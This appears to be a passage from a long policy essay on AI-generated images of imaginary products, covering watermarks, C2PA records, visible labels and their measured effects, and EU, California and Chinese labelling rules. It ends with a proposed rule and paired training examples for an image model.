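A developer can also recognise its pictures without putting anything in the file. It stores a fingerprint of each picture its model produces in a database, and later compares a suspect picture's fingerprint with those. Unlike the hash in a C2PA record, this kind of fingerprint changes only slightly when somebody crops or compresses the picture, so the search looks for near matches.

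A larger fingerprint database produces more false matches. Suppose an unrelated photograph has a one in a trillion chance of matching any one stored fingerprint. In a database of a billion fingerprints, about one such photograph in a thousand would match something. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, or 200 billion in about 50 weeks, and with that many fingerprints nearly one photograph in five would match. False matches may be more common for product pictures, since two steel kettles on white backgrounds look much alike.

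Gowal and colleagues therefore expect a developer to delete old fingerprints eventually, and they see the method mainly as a supplement. For example, a developer worried about forged watermarks could also require a suspect picture to match a stored fingerprint. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) similarly think fingerprints can't give the public a reliable answer but can help investigators who examine a case by hand. If a marketplace reported a fake kettle shop to OpenAI, a match might lead the company to the account that made the picture, and perhaps to that account's other pictures.

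### Who adds marks and who can read them

OpenAI has attached signed C2PA records to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both because the signed record holds more information and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also runs a public page for checking whether a file carries its own marks.

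Google's detector covers more companies. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google says support for Apple is coming soon. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on October 7 that the detector was open to the public. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and its checking tools in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day.

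The 180 billion figure measures how much Google marks, not how many AI pictures have no mark. The detector can't recognise a picture from a company that uses a different watermark, or from an open-weight model whose user has switched the watermark off. A million checks a day is only about one for every 570 images that people make with OpenAI's models alone.

Google and OpenAI both limit how many files outsiders can check. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms of Google's public site ban bulk checking by software. OpenAI strictly limits its service for developers. One reason is security. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from a public detector's answers, so making one available to shoppers also helps people trying to fool it.

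### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

Modern watermarks survive most accidental changes to a picture. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible watermarks, found that many recent designs tolerate moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, while several early ones did poorly. But good laboratory results don't guarantee that a product will work well. Constantin recalls that in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's checking tool missed some cropped versions of the company's own AI images.

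Deliberate removal is a harder problem. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which researchers removed marks made with open-source tools, or moved them onto other pictures. One group proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try instead to make attacks on SynthID slow and expensive.

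How much this matters depends on whether the person using the image has a reason to attack the mark. The marketing colleague probably doesn't know the watermark is there and won't spend an evening removing it. A seller who expects to take $5,000 for robes that don't exist might remove it, or might use a generator that adds no mark. So marks should work best against honest mistakes and low-effort fraud.

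If somebody could forge a mark by copying it onto an honest shop's photograph of a real kettle, the shop would appear to be using AI. SynthID's designers try to prevent this by making each mark depend on the picture that carries it. But viewers may be misled even without a forgery. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a case from the Microsoft study in which an attacker makes a small AI edit to a genuine photo and attaches an accurate record of the edit. Viewers who see the record may conclude that the whole photo is fake.

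### What a mark is evidence of

A mark on a picture of a kettle supports the claim that AI made or edited the picture, though Google's detector doesn't distinguish between the two. The mark doesn't support the claim that the kettle is made up or that the seller is dishonest.

Four listings for the same kettle show how much these claims can differ. The table applies when any AI tools involved add marks and the marks survive.

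| Listing | Mark found | Seller has the kettle | Seller is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture, and the seller will ship nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Generated picture on a page that clearly takes advance orders | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Photograph of a kettle in stock, with an AI background | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph stolen from another shop | No | No | No |

C2PA says its records show whether the information in them is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether it is true. OpenAI tells users that its checker can't confirm that a picture is accurate or presented in the right context, and that it doesn't identify who made the picture or why.

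The same gap appears in the other test requests. A shopper can't learn from a mark on the robe picture whether the clothing chain ever sold the robe. A mark on the car seat picture is a reason to ask for the test certificate, but a generated advertisement for a seat that passed every test could have the same mark.

### What a clean scan is worth

A scan that finds nothing is easy to misread as proof of a real photograph. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 listing photos and 30% of them are AI-made. Half of these have a mark that the marketplace can read, and the detector never raises a false alarm. (These figures are invented.)

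- The scan flags 150 of the 300 AI-made photos and misses the other 150.
- It flags none of the 700 real photographs.
- That leaves 850 photos with no mark, of which 150 are AI-made.

A photo with a clean scan therefore has a 150/850, or about 18%, chance of being AI-made. The scan is useful because it lowers the estimate from 30%, but it isn't enough to call the photo verified.

In general, if a is the share of photos that are AI-made and k is the share of those with a readable mark, the chance that an unmarked photo is AI-made is

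a(1 − k) / (1 − ak)

If 30% of the photos are AI-made and 90% of those have readable marks, a photo with no detected mark has about a 4% chance of being AI-made. If only 10% have readable marks, the chance is 28%, hardly better than not scanning. The share with readable marks can be low even though SynthID survives more than 99% of harsh edits in the laboratory, because that figure covers only pictures that had the mark to begin with. Getting more generators to add marks may therefore raise that share more than making the marks tougher.

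Fraudsters' photos may also be less likely to carry a readable mark than other AI-made photos. Suppose 20 of the 300 AI-made photos belong to fraudulent listings, and only two of those have a readable mark, compared with 148 of the 280 from honest listings. Then 2 of the 150 marked photos are fraudulent, or 1.3%, compared with 18 of the 850 unmarked photos, or 2.1%. In this example, a marked photo is slightly less likely to be fraudulent than an unmarked one, and a marketplace that treated marks as a sign of dishonesty and deleted every marked listing would remove 74 honest listings for each fraudulent one.

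### The kettle reaches a marketplace

The kettle picture left ChatGPT with a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The designer pasted it into a slide, and the colleague took a screenshot of the slide, which removed the record. The colleague then listed the kettle on a marketplace, which shrank and compressed the picture. The watermark probably survived these changes.

A shopper could save the picture and upload it to Google's detector, but hardly anyone will do that for a $90 kettle. The marketplace is much better placed to check, because it receives the file before shrinking it, sees every listing, and knows the seller's history. It can't use Google's public site, which bans bulk checking, but it could apply to OpenAI for higher limits. In May 2026, Google also announced a detection service for its business cloud customers, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev.

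No large marketplace appears to have announced that it scans product photos for C2PA records or SynthID, though some may do so quietly. Marketplaces' published rules depend mostly on what sellers disclose. *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that in July 2026 Amazon told outside sellers to add certain keywords to the metadata of images that show AI-generated people. Amazon acted after New York began requiring advertisers to disclose such people, and it promised to show shoppers a notice "where possible". The rule doesn't cover images without people, such as a photo of a kettle on a white background.

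Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, has chosen a rule that fits imaginary products much better. On October 22, it announced that each listing must include at least one unaltered photo of the actual item against a real background (Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). Sellers can add AI images as long as they accurately show what the buyer will receive. The announcement gave no start date.

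This treats honest sellers fairly well. Someone who photographed a real kettle in a dark kitchen and used AI to put it on a sunny shelf can keep that picture and add the original. That takes a minute, while a seller with no kettle has nothing to photograph. Etsy also makes exceptions for digital products, items printed on demand and customised items, according to Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026). The exceptions are sensible, since a mug with the buyer's name on it doesn't exist until it's ordered, but sellers can abuse them by falsely describing an item as made to order.

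A dishonest seller could still generate the "unaltered" photo, and the casual snapshot from the third test request would be ideal for this. A scan would be useful here because a mark on a photo presented as unaltered directly contradicts the seller's claim, while a mark on an ordinary listing picture shows only that AI was involved, which the rules allow. The marketplace should still ask the seller before punishing anyone, because the seller may have used a phone's AI tool to erase a stain from the counter without thinking of it as an alteration. It could request another photo with a handwritten order number beside the kettle, or a short video.

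The signed record would be the best defence for sellers who only replaced a background. It can list the original photograph as an ingredient and describe the edit, and Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show people where the edits are. But uploads tend to destroy this record, so they suggest having the watermark carry an identifier that points to a stored copy. A marketplace that found only the watermark could then retrieve the full history. Young and colleagues tested 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, and The Decoder reports that only 20 gave results they would call high-confidence. Each of those relied on a verified signed record, either in the file or in storage.

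A marketplace could instead ask sellers for photographs signed by the camera. This would let honest sellers show that their pictures came from a camera, but Young and colleagues think ordinary offline cameras aren't secure enough to support high-confidence results. Even a secure camera's signature proves only that the camera took the picture, and the seller may not own the product shown.

For a given kind of fraud, the share of harm that an invisible mark prevents is roughly the product of three other shares: the fraudulent pictures that still have a readable mark, the marked pictures that somebody scans, and the scans that lead somebody to stop the sale. If these are 10%, 50% and 50%, the mark prevents 2.5% of the harm. If neither marketplaces nor shoppers scan pictures, it prevents none. Developers should still add the mark because it puts almost no burden on the designer, but they can't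 yet count on it to make a risky picture safe.

### A field for imaginary products

A mark doesn't show whether the product exists, so it would help to add a field to the record that reads "imaginary product". Developers could already do this, because C2PA allows custom assertions. A marketplace that found the field in a listing's image could ask the seller whether the product is available yet.

It is hard to know when to fill it in, because the model can't tell whether a kettle matching the description is in the requester's warehouse. A fraudster won't volunteer that there isn't one. If the model guessed, it would label some real products as imaginary, and OpenAI would be signing a statement it couldn't check.

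The field could also become outdated. If the company starts making the kettle in June, a record from the previous December would still describe it as imaginary. The wording could include a date to prevent this, as in "not yet made on December 5, 2026, according to the requester."

It would be safer for the system to record only what it can detect, such as whether it generated the kettle from text alone or from an uploaded photograph. C2PA's ingredients can already hold this information. A label such as "Made from a text description, with no source photograph" would separate most generated products from photographs with a new background, which is the distinction a marketplace needs most. It wouldn't prove that the kettle is imaginary, because an honest seller might describe a real one.

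Requesters could still choose to add the "imaginary product" field. The designer might welcome it as protection against a careless colleague, and the inventor of the water purifier might welcome it as a way to be open with backers. Crowdfunding sites could require it. It would do little to prevent fraud, and developers shouldn't advertise it as fraud protection.

### Marks that identify the requester

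A mark could also help catch fraudsters if it showed who requested the picture. Thirty-three bits are enough to give more than 8.5 billion people a different number, and the partner version of SynthID carries 136 bits. With such a mark, a marketplace could discover that forty fake shops all used pictures from one account, which would be better evidence than anything in the wording of the requests.

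The harm would fall on everybody else. If a designer posted a kettle concept anonymously, anyone with the right decoder could link it to the designer's other pictures. The consequences could be far worse for someone who makes pictures mocking their government. Most people wouldn't know about an invisible number and couldn't easily remove it, unlike a name in a caption. And if a forger managed to move a mark from one picture to another, an innocent person's number could turn up in a fake shop's pictures.

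Current systems mostly avoid identifying the person who made an image. OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or an individual creator from a check's result. Under C2PA, naming a person requires a separate statement with its own signature, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* sets out. A picture can therefore have a trusted record from OpenAI that doesn't name the designer. Microsoft has released a prototype of techniques that would also hide the signer's identity.

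Checking a picture can also expose information. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours, as Rijo notes. OpenAI's option to retain no data doesn't cover these checks. A marketplace that sent every new listing photo to a developer would show that company its sellers' products, perhaps before they went on sale.

The developer usually already has records that link a picture to an account, so the mark doesn't need to contain the requester's identity. It could carry a random number that only the developer can match to an account. When a marketplace reports a fraud, the developer could look up the number, check the account's other requests and ban the account if the evidence is good enough, without telling the marketplace who the person is. People would have to trust the developer with those records, and a court could order the company to hand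 them over. But the developer could act against the forty fake shops without letting everyone who sees a kettle picture trace the person who requested it.

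## Visible labels and what the default should be

An invisible mark on a picture of a kettle that doesn't exist helps only the shoppers who scan it, while a visible label reaches everyone who sees the picture, unless someone has cropped it off. How much the label helps depends on its wording, and it may also make shoppers more wary of honest sellers.

### The wording of the label

For a shopper about to spend $90 on a kettle, whether the kettle exists matters much more than how somebody made the picture. The label "Concept image, product not yet made" is therefore more useful than "AI-generated". The shopper can't tell from "AI-generated", or from an invisible mark, whether there is a kettle to deliver.

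The model usually can't tell whether a visible label such as "product not yet made" would be true. An "imaginary product" field in a signed record has the same problem, but a wrong label does more damage because customers read it. A seller with 500 kettles in stock would lose sales if the system printed "product not yet made" under the picture. Unlike the picture, the label would also be the service's own sincere assertion, so a developer that followed the honesty norms in Claude's constitution wouldn't print it on a guess.

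A visible label, like a signed record, can safely state how the service made the picture. A kettle drawn from text alone could be labelled "AI-generated from a description, not a photograph", which corrects the belief that somebody photographed a kettle. If the service edited a photograph of a real kettle to show it in a sunnier kitchen, "photograph edited with AI" would be accurate.

The model can use the label "concept image" when the requester says the product doesn't exist. People may lie about their purposes to get a picture, but a seller has little to gain by falsely claiming that a product doesn't exist. If the inventor of the water purifier says there is no prototype, the model can believe this and offer the label "Concept image, no prototype yet".

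Some labels sound like accusations. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, describe earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI content but thought "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant that somebody intended to mislead them. A designer could fairly object to "manipulated" on a mock-up. Meta hurriedly changed even "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that the company had wrongly flagged their images.

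### Whether labels correct false beliefs

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several label wordings on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post with a label and some without, and they later rated how much they believed its claims.

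In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small change compared with how much people's answers typically vary. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. This gives some support to adding "not a photograph" or "concept image" to "AI-generated", although the experiments didn't test those words.

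Every post in these experiments was misleading, so they can't show how a label affects an honest one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included honest posts in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw the wrong labelling on one in three posts.

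The label helped a little with the false claims that had AI images. Participants correctly rejected these 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% with one. Wrong answers therefore fell from 17.9% to 15.1%, so the label prevented roughly one false belief in six. This is close to the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that a label prevents a fifth of the harm. But these were news posts, and participants rejected most of the false claims even without labels. A shopper who wants a kettle may be less suspicious and may not notice small type under the picture.

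The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. One explanation for the second effect is the "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some posts assume that somebody has checked the rest. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that the labels may have distracted people from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

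Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut instead of thinking harder about each claim. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. They relied on the labels even in the group where many labels were wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) also suggests that a label can affect viewers before they finish evaluating the picture.

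If shoppers behave in the same way, an honest seller who labels an accurate AI picture of a kettle in stock would lose some customers. A stolen photograph of the same kettle would carry no label, so it might look a little more trustworthy than before. A fraudster who removed the label from a generated picture might benefit too.

Unlabelled AI content is already common. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, found that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample had no label, and 41% in its second. Creators themselves had added all but one of the labels on the TikTok videos. A marketplace that relied on sellers to label their own images would get labels mostly from the sellers least likely to mislead buyers.

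### What a label costs an honest seller

Advertising experiments come closer to product listings. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises research by Anindya Ghose and colleagues, who compared advertisements by human experts with ones that AI had edited or made from scratch. Those made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' versions. But telling people that AI had made an advertisement reduced clicks by 31.5%.

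The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the drop in clicks came from a field test, and that ads did best when AI had also designed the product's packaging. Those ads are close to pictures of imaginary products.

Suppose both figures applied to the same kettle advertisement. If a human expert's version got 1,000 clicks, an undisclosed AI version would get up to 1,190 and a disclosed one about 815. The seller would do best by using AI without disclosing it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how social media platforms label AI content, similarly warns that lower engagement with labelled posts could discourage people from disclosing AI use.

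Clicks don't measure beliefs, though. Some people may have skipped the advertisement because they realised the product might not look like the picture, in which case the label worked. Others may just dislike AI. NYU's summary doesn't separate these explanations or give a sample size. The clicks are also somewhat at odds with the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which an "AI-generated" label barely changed how willing people said they were to share or like a post. People may behave differently when shopping, or may not predict their own behaviour well.

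The penalty can extend to the seller. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. A compulsory label would at least treat all honest AI users alike. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a milder result. Among 617 people shown AI-generated videos, labels made the videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust.

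How much a label deters shoppers may also depend on the product. Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, studied product pictures that included a person and varied whether the label described the person as AI-generated or human. The AI label made the pictures seem eerie and made people less willing to express themselves through the product. The effect was stronger for symbolic products, which people buy partly to express who they are, and disappeared for functional ones. A label might therefore deter buyers of a fashionable robe more than buyers of a kettle. But Cheng and Nam labelled the person in the picture, and a shopper may care more about whether the robe is real.

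Sellers may be able to win back some trust by being more open. Kim (2026), in *When AI admits its flaws*, tested AI-generated advertisements on 474 people. All the advertisements carried the same AI label, and some also admitted to flaws. A direct admission made the brand seem most authentic, and the type of admission accounted for about 13% of the variation in authenticity ratings. "Concept image, no prototype yet" is a similar admission, so it might hurt a sincere inventor less than a bare "AI-generated", though nobody appears to have tested this on crowdfunding backers.

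### Four possible defaults

A service could add no visible labels, put one on every picture with no way to turn it off, add one that requesters can turn off, or label only certain categories of picture.

On August 14, 2026, Google announced that users could hide the visible Gemini mark on pictures from its Gemini app with a setting called "Media watermark". Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI-Generated Media* (2026) quotes Google vice president Josh Woodward, who said the option wouldn't be available in countries where the law requires the mark. The invisible SynthID watermark stays, according to Bonk's *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content* (2026).

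Designers have good reasons to want the switch. A label is a nuisance in a meeting about ten possible handles, and it can interfere with later work. In *Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes feeding marked pictures into Flow, Google's video tool. Flow treated the star-shaped mark as an object in the scene, so the mark stayed, moved or became distorted from frame to frame. The user says invisible marks had never caused this problem.

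A visible label helps shoppers because they can read it without software or special knowledge. Unlike the heading on the designer's slide, a label inside the picture would have stayed with the kettle image on the shop page. It also puts the burden on the people who benefit from the picture.

A label that people can switch off works better against mistakes than against fraud. The marketing colleague doesn't want to deceive anyone, and would probably stop after noticing "AI-generated from a description, not a photograph" under the kettle. Someone selling robes that don't exist knows the label will reduce sales and will turn it off in a few seconds.

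Removing the switch stops fewer frauds than it might seem to, because a fraudster can still crop the label off or paint over it with another program. A label across the middle of the kettle would be harder to remove but would make the picture useless for judging the design.

These invented figures show how the considerations balance. Suppose, as before, that ten of 1,000 requesters are planning fraud and that $1,000 of the harm they do depends on the pictures. Suppose also that honest people's mistakes with the other pictures cost shoppers $200. A label that can't be turned off annoys each honest requester as much as losing 50 cents would, and prevents a fifth of the fraud and 80% of the mistakes. A label that can be turned off is only as bad for each honest requester as losing five cents. But it prevents just 2% of the fraud, and only half of the mistakes because some designers turn it off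 before a colleague copies the picture.

| Default | Fraud harm prevented | Mistake harm prevented | Cost to honest requesters | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible label | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Label with a switch | $20 | $100 | $50 | $70 |
| Label without a switch | $200 | $160 | $495 | −$135 |

On these figures, the label with a switch is the best of the three options, and nearly all of its benefit comes from preventing honest mistakes. If 3% of requesters were planning fraud instead of 1%, the label without a switch would be better, with a net benefit of $275 compared with about $112. The right default therefore depends on the share of requesters planning fraud, which has not been measured.

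Google's switch for the visible label is in the settings menu, so a designer who turns the label off for a pitch may well leave it off when making a picture for a shop page later. A better switch would appear each time somebody downloads a picture. The service could also offer both versions, with the labelled one selected by default, so that the designer could put the clean copy on the slide and give marketing the labelled one.

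Labelling only some categories of image would spare most designers the label, but the categories can't depend on the purpose users state, because sellers would stop mentioning their shops if the model labelled only pictures for shops. A compulsory label fits better in the listing tool of a marketplace or crowdfunding site, where the purpose is clear whatever the user types. If the user hasn't uploaded a photograph of the product, the tool could add "AI-generated from a description, not a photograph" and give no option to turn the label off.

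Labelling by category may strengthen the implied truth effect, since viewers would see more AI pictures without labels. The focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran before their survey suggested that people wanted labels on all AI images. But labelling every picture that leaves the service wouldn't remove the effect, because stolen photographs and pictures from other generators would still have no label.

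For ordinary requests such as the bare kettle, the best default is probably a label that the requester can switch off for each picture. Listing and crowdfunding tools should apply the label with no option to switch it off. This would prevent many honest mistakes with little inconvenience to designers, though it wouldn't stop a determined fraudster.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. A "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name. OpenAI is a provider, and so is an operator that sells its own design tool built on OpenAI's model, though the operator may rely on the marks OpenAI adds. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

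Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated pictures in a machine-readable way and make a means of detecting the marks available. Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly disclose "deep fakes". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, explain both duties, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but gave deployers no extra time.

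The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. On a plain reading, a picture of a kettle that never existed might not qualify, because there is no existing kettle for it to resemble.

The Commission reads "existing" much more broadly. A picture qualifies if it resembles something that "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and consumer goods count as objects. The Commission excludes only unrealistic things that have no potential to mislead, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. The steel kettle easily meets this test, and so does the pocket-sized water purifier, unless it does something physically impossible.

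According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, some in the tech industry had hoped that the Commission would narrow its earlier drafts, but it didn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A seller could argue that the word "existing" adds very little if it covers everything plausible. The Commission's best reply is that the rule is meant to reduce deception and fraud, and a picture of a robe that nobody makes can cheat a shopper as easily as a picture of a real one. The kettle also resembles existing kettles in general, even if it matches none in particular. The Commission's reading therefore seems more likely to prevail.

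A picture that resembles an existing object must also be capable of misleading people in the setting where they see it. The Commission says photorealism makes this more likely but is not decisive. Deployers have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI. A picture can meet this condition even if the deployer doesn't intend to mislead anyone, as under the American test for deceptive advertising.

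Two of the Commission's examples involve products. An AI-generated advertisement that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deep fake. An advertisement showing a real car against an AI-generated background doesn't, as long as it isn't likely to mislead people about the car.

Deployers can't meet their duty with an invisible mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. A voluntary code of practice gives details, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced its final version on June 10. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers, explains that a label on a picture must include the letters "AI". The label should be part of the picture where practicable and stay visible against any background. The code encourages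 businesses to add whether AI generated or modified the picture, and it offers optional icons. It doesn't seem to call for disclosing whether the product exists.

A company that breaks these rules may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A label doesn't make a misleading advertisement lawful, so adding "AI" to the corner of the picture doesn't protect someone who sells kettles that don't exist.

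Article 50 seems to allow Google to let users switch off Gemini's visible mark. It requires only machine-readable marks from providers, and the European Commission treats visible ones as an optional way to help deployers. If a seller in Paris switches off the mark and uses a misleading picture in a listing, the seller is responsible for adding a visible label.

The Commission also exempts some industrial tools from machine-readable marking. The exemption applies only if the output is strictly technical, is seen only by a limited group of professionals within the organisations concerned, and isn't intended to be shared outside them. It doesn't cover public or consumer-facing systems, so an image of a kettle made with ChatGPT needs a mark even if it never leaves the design department. A technical drawing from a manufacturer's internal engineering software might not need one.

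### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, which began as Senate Bill 942 in 2024, covers developers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. As far as feasible, they must put a hidden disclosure in each picture with the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible disclosure that the picture is AI-generated. Because users can decline it, the Act allows the visible label to be on or off by default.

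The Act was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but Assembly Bill 853, signed in October 2025, moved the date to August 2, 2026, when the EU's duties began. From January 1, 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show people the provenance information in files and bars them from knowingly removing it. Its definition of these platforms lists social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines, but not marketplaces. A shop listing for the kettle could therefore still lose its signed record after that date.

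China makes visible labels the default under its measures for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1, 2025. Services whose output could confuse the public must put a visible label on the pictures they generate and a hidden one in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label.

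Article 9 of the measures makes an exception that suits designers, letting a user ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may supply it once its user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. It must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. The exception doesn't cover the hidden label.

This is stricter than Google's switch but much less inconvenient than a permanent label. A designer can still get an unlabelled picture for a slide, and a fraudster's request for one would leave evidence. The record is useful only if it leads to a real person, and a fraudster can avoid creating one by cropping the label or using an open-weight model. Even so, developers elsewhere could easily copy the idea by recording in a user's account when they switch the label off. If a marketplace later reported a fake shop, the developer could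 check whether the shop's owner had removed the labels from all forty of its pictures.

### Who must disclose

The table shows how these rules apply to three of the test requests if the developer is large enough to fall under California's Act and offers its service in all three places. It leaves out consumer protection law, which can also require disclosure.

| Request | European Union | California | China |
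|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle for a design pitch | The developer adds a machine-readable mark. The designer's company probably needs no visible label. | The developer adds a hidden disclosure and offers a visible one. The designer can decline it. | The developer adds visible and hidden labels. The designer can ask for a copy without the visible one. |
| Kettle snapshot for a shop listing | The developer adds the mark, and the seller must add a visible label. | The developer has the same duties. The Act doesn't require the seller to disclose. | The developer adds both labels, and the seller must declare the picture when posting it. |
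| Water purifier for crowdfunding | The developer adds the mark, and the inventor must probably add a visible label. | The developer has the same duties. The Act doesn't require the inventor to disclose. | The developer adds both labels, and the inventor must declare the picture when posting it. |

The pitch probably needs no visible label in the EU because the product team knows the kettle is only a proposal. That changes if the marketing colleague puts the picture on the shop page. The Commission treats the company, not its individual employees, as the deployer, so the company can't excuse the missing label by saying the designer made the picture for a meeting.

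A seller who has real kettles would probably still need to label the invented snapshot. In the Commission's view, authenticity includes whether a picture's source and the way it was made are what they purport to be. The snapshot looks like a phone photograph but isn't one, even if the kettle in the box matches it exactly.

The inventor of the water purifier probably counts as a deployer, since raising money from the public to make a product is hardly a personal, non-professional activity. A clear "AI" label in the corner of the picture might satisfy Article 50, but backers would still not know that there is no prototype unless the inventor said so separately.

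## Training a model to follow the policy

A developer needs its own policy on whether its image model should draw a retailer's name on a robe, or a blurry kettle for a shop page, because the laws on AI labels don't cover those decisions. The developer also has to train the parts of its image service to follow that policy.

### A written rule

The responses that seemed best for the six test requests fit into a short rule:

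- Draw photoreal pictures of imaginary products, whether or not the requester gives a purpose.
- Leave real brand names off the product unless the request comes from the brand's verified account. Always leave off certification marks. Tell the requester about the change.
- If a picture for a sales page is supposed to look like somebody's own snapshot, offer to edit a real photo. If there isn't one, draw an obvious studio rendering.
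- Let the requester switch off the visible label, except in tools for shop listings or crowdfunding. If the requester says there is no prototype, put that on the label.
- Ask a question only if the answer would change the picture.
- Refuse if the requester says they plan to cheat someone.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are much longer and more general, so a rule like this would add detail to them.

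The developer should also write down the reasons for the rule, such as that blur and clutter in a sales page photo suggest that somebody has the product. These reasons can guide the model when a request falls outside the rule. For example, someone might ask for a phone snapshot of an unbuilt holiday cottage to put on a rental site. A cottage isn't a product in the usual sense, so a model that had learned only the rule might draw it, but one that had also learned why the kettle snapshot misleads shoppers would have grounds to treat the cottage the same way.

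The rule has two drawbacks. Someone who asks, purely for fun, for a kettle that a famous phone company might make gets a kettle with no logo. The rule also protects a large clothing chain better than a village shop, because the model can leave off only the names it recognises.

A worked example applies the rule to one request. The example for the robe would contain the request and brief reasoning that the chain is real, the account isn't verified, and a buyer can judge the cut and colour without the name. It would then give instructions for drawing a robe with a blank label, and a sentence telling the requester about the change.

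### Pairs of requests

A model can learn the wrong rule from worked examples. If every real brand in the training material appears on a robe and every harmless request is for a kettle, the model may learn to be careful about robes rather than real brands. Pairs of requests that differ in one fact help prevent this.

| First request | Second request | Right responses | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
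| A robe with an invented chain's name | The same robe with a real chain's name | Draw the first name and leave the second label blank | It matters whether the brand is real |
| A steel kettle | A steel lamp | Draw both | The kind of product doesn't matter |
| The kettle "for a pitch" | The kettle with no purpose given | Draw the same picture | A harmless purpose unlocks nothing |
| A car seat with a cartoon sticker | The same seat with a certification mark | Draw the sticker, but leave a blank panel for the mark | The mark is the problem, not the car seat |
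| A blurry kettle with no use given | The same kettle for a shop listing | Draw the first, and offer to edit a real photo for the second | A stated use can change what a picture seems to prove |
| "A concept photo of my kettle" | "A fake photo of my kettle", from someone writing in a second language | Draw both | Clumsy wording isn't evidence of fraud |

The shop listing pair mainly helps honest sellers, because a dishonest one can leave out the shop.

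Developers can produce pairs with little effort. Thirty products, four photographic styles and five stated purposes make 600 combinations, and writing each one with an invented brand and again with a real brand gives 600 pairs. Every product, style and purpose then appears as often with an invented brand as with a real one, so none of them predicts the right response. Developers should keep some products out of training to test the model on them later.

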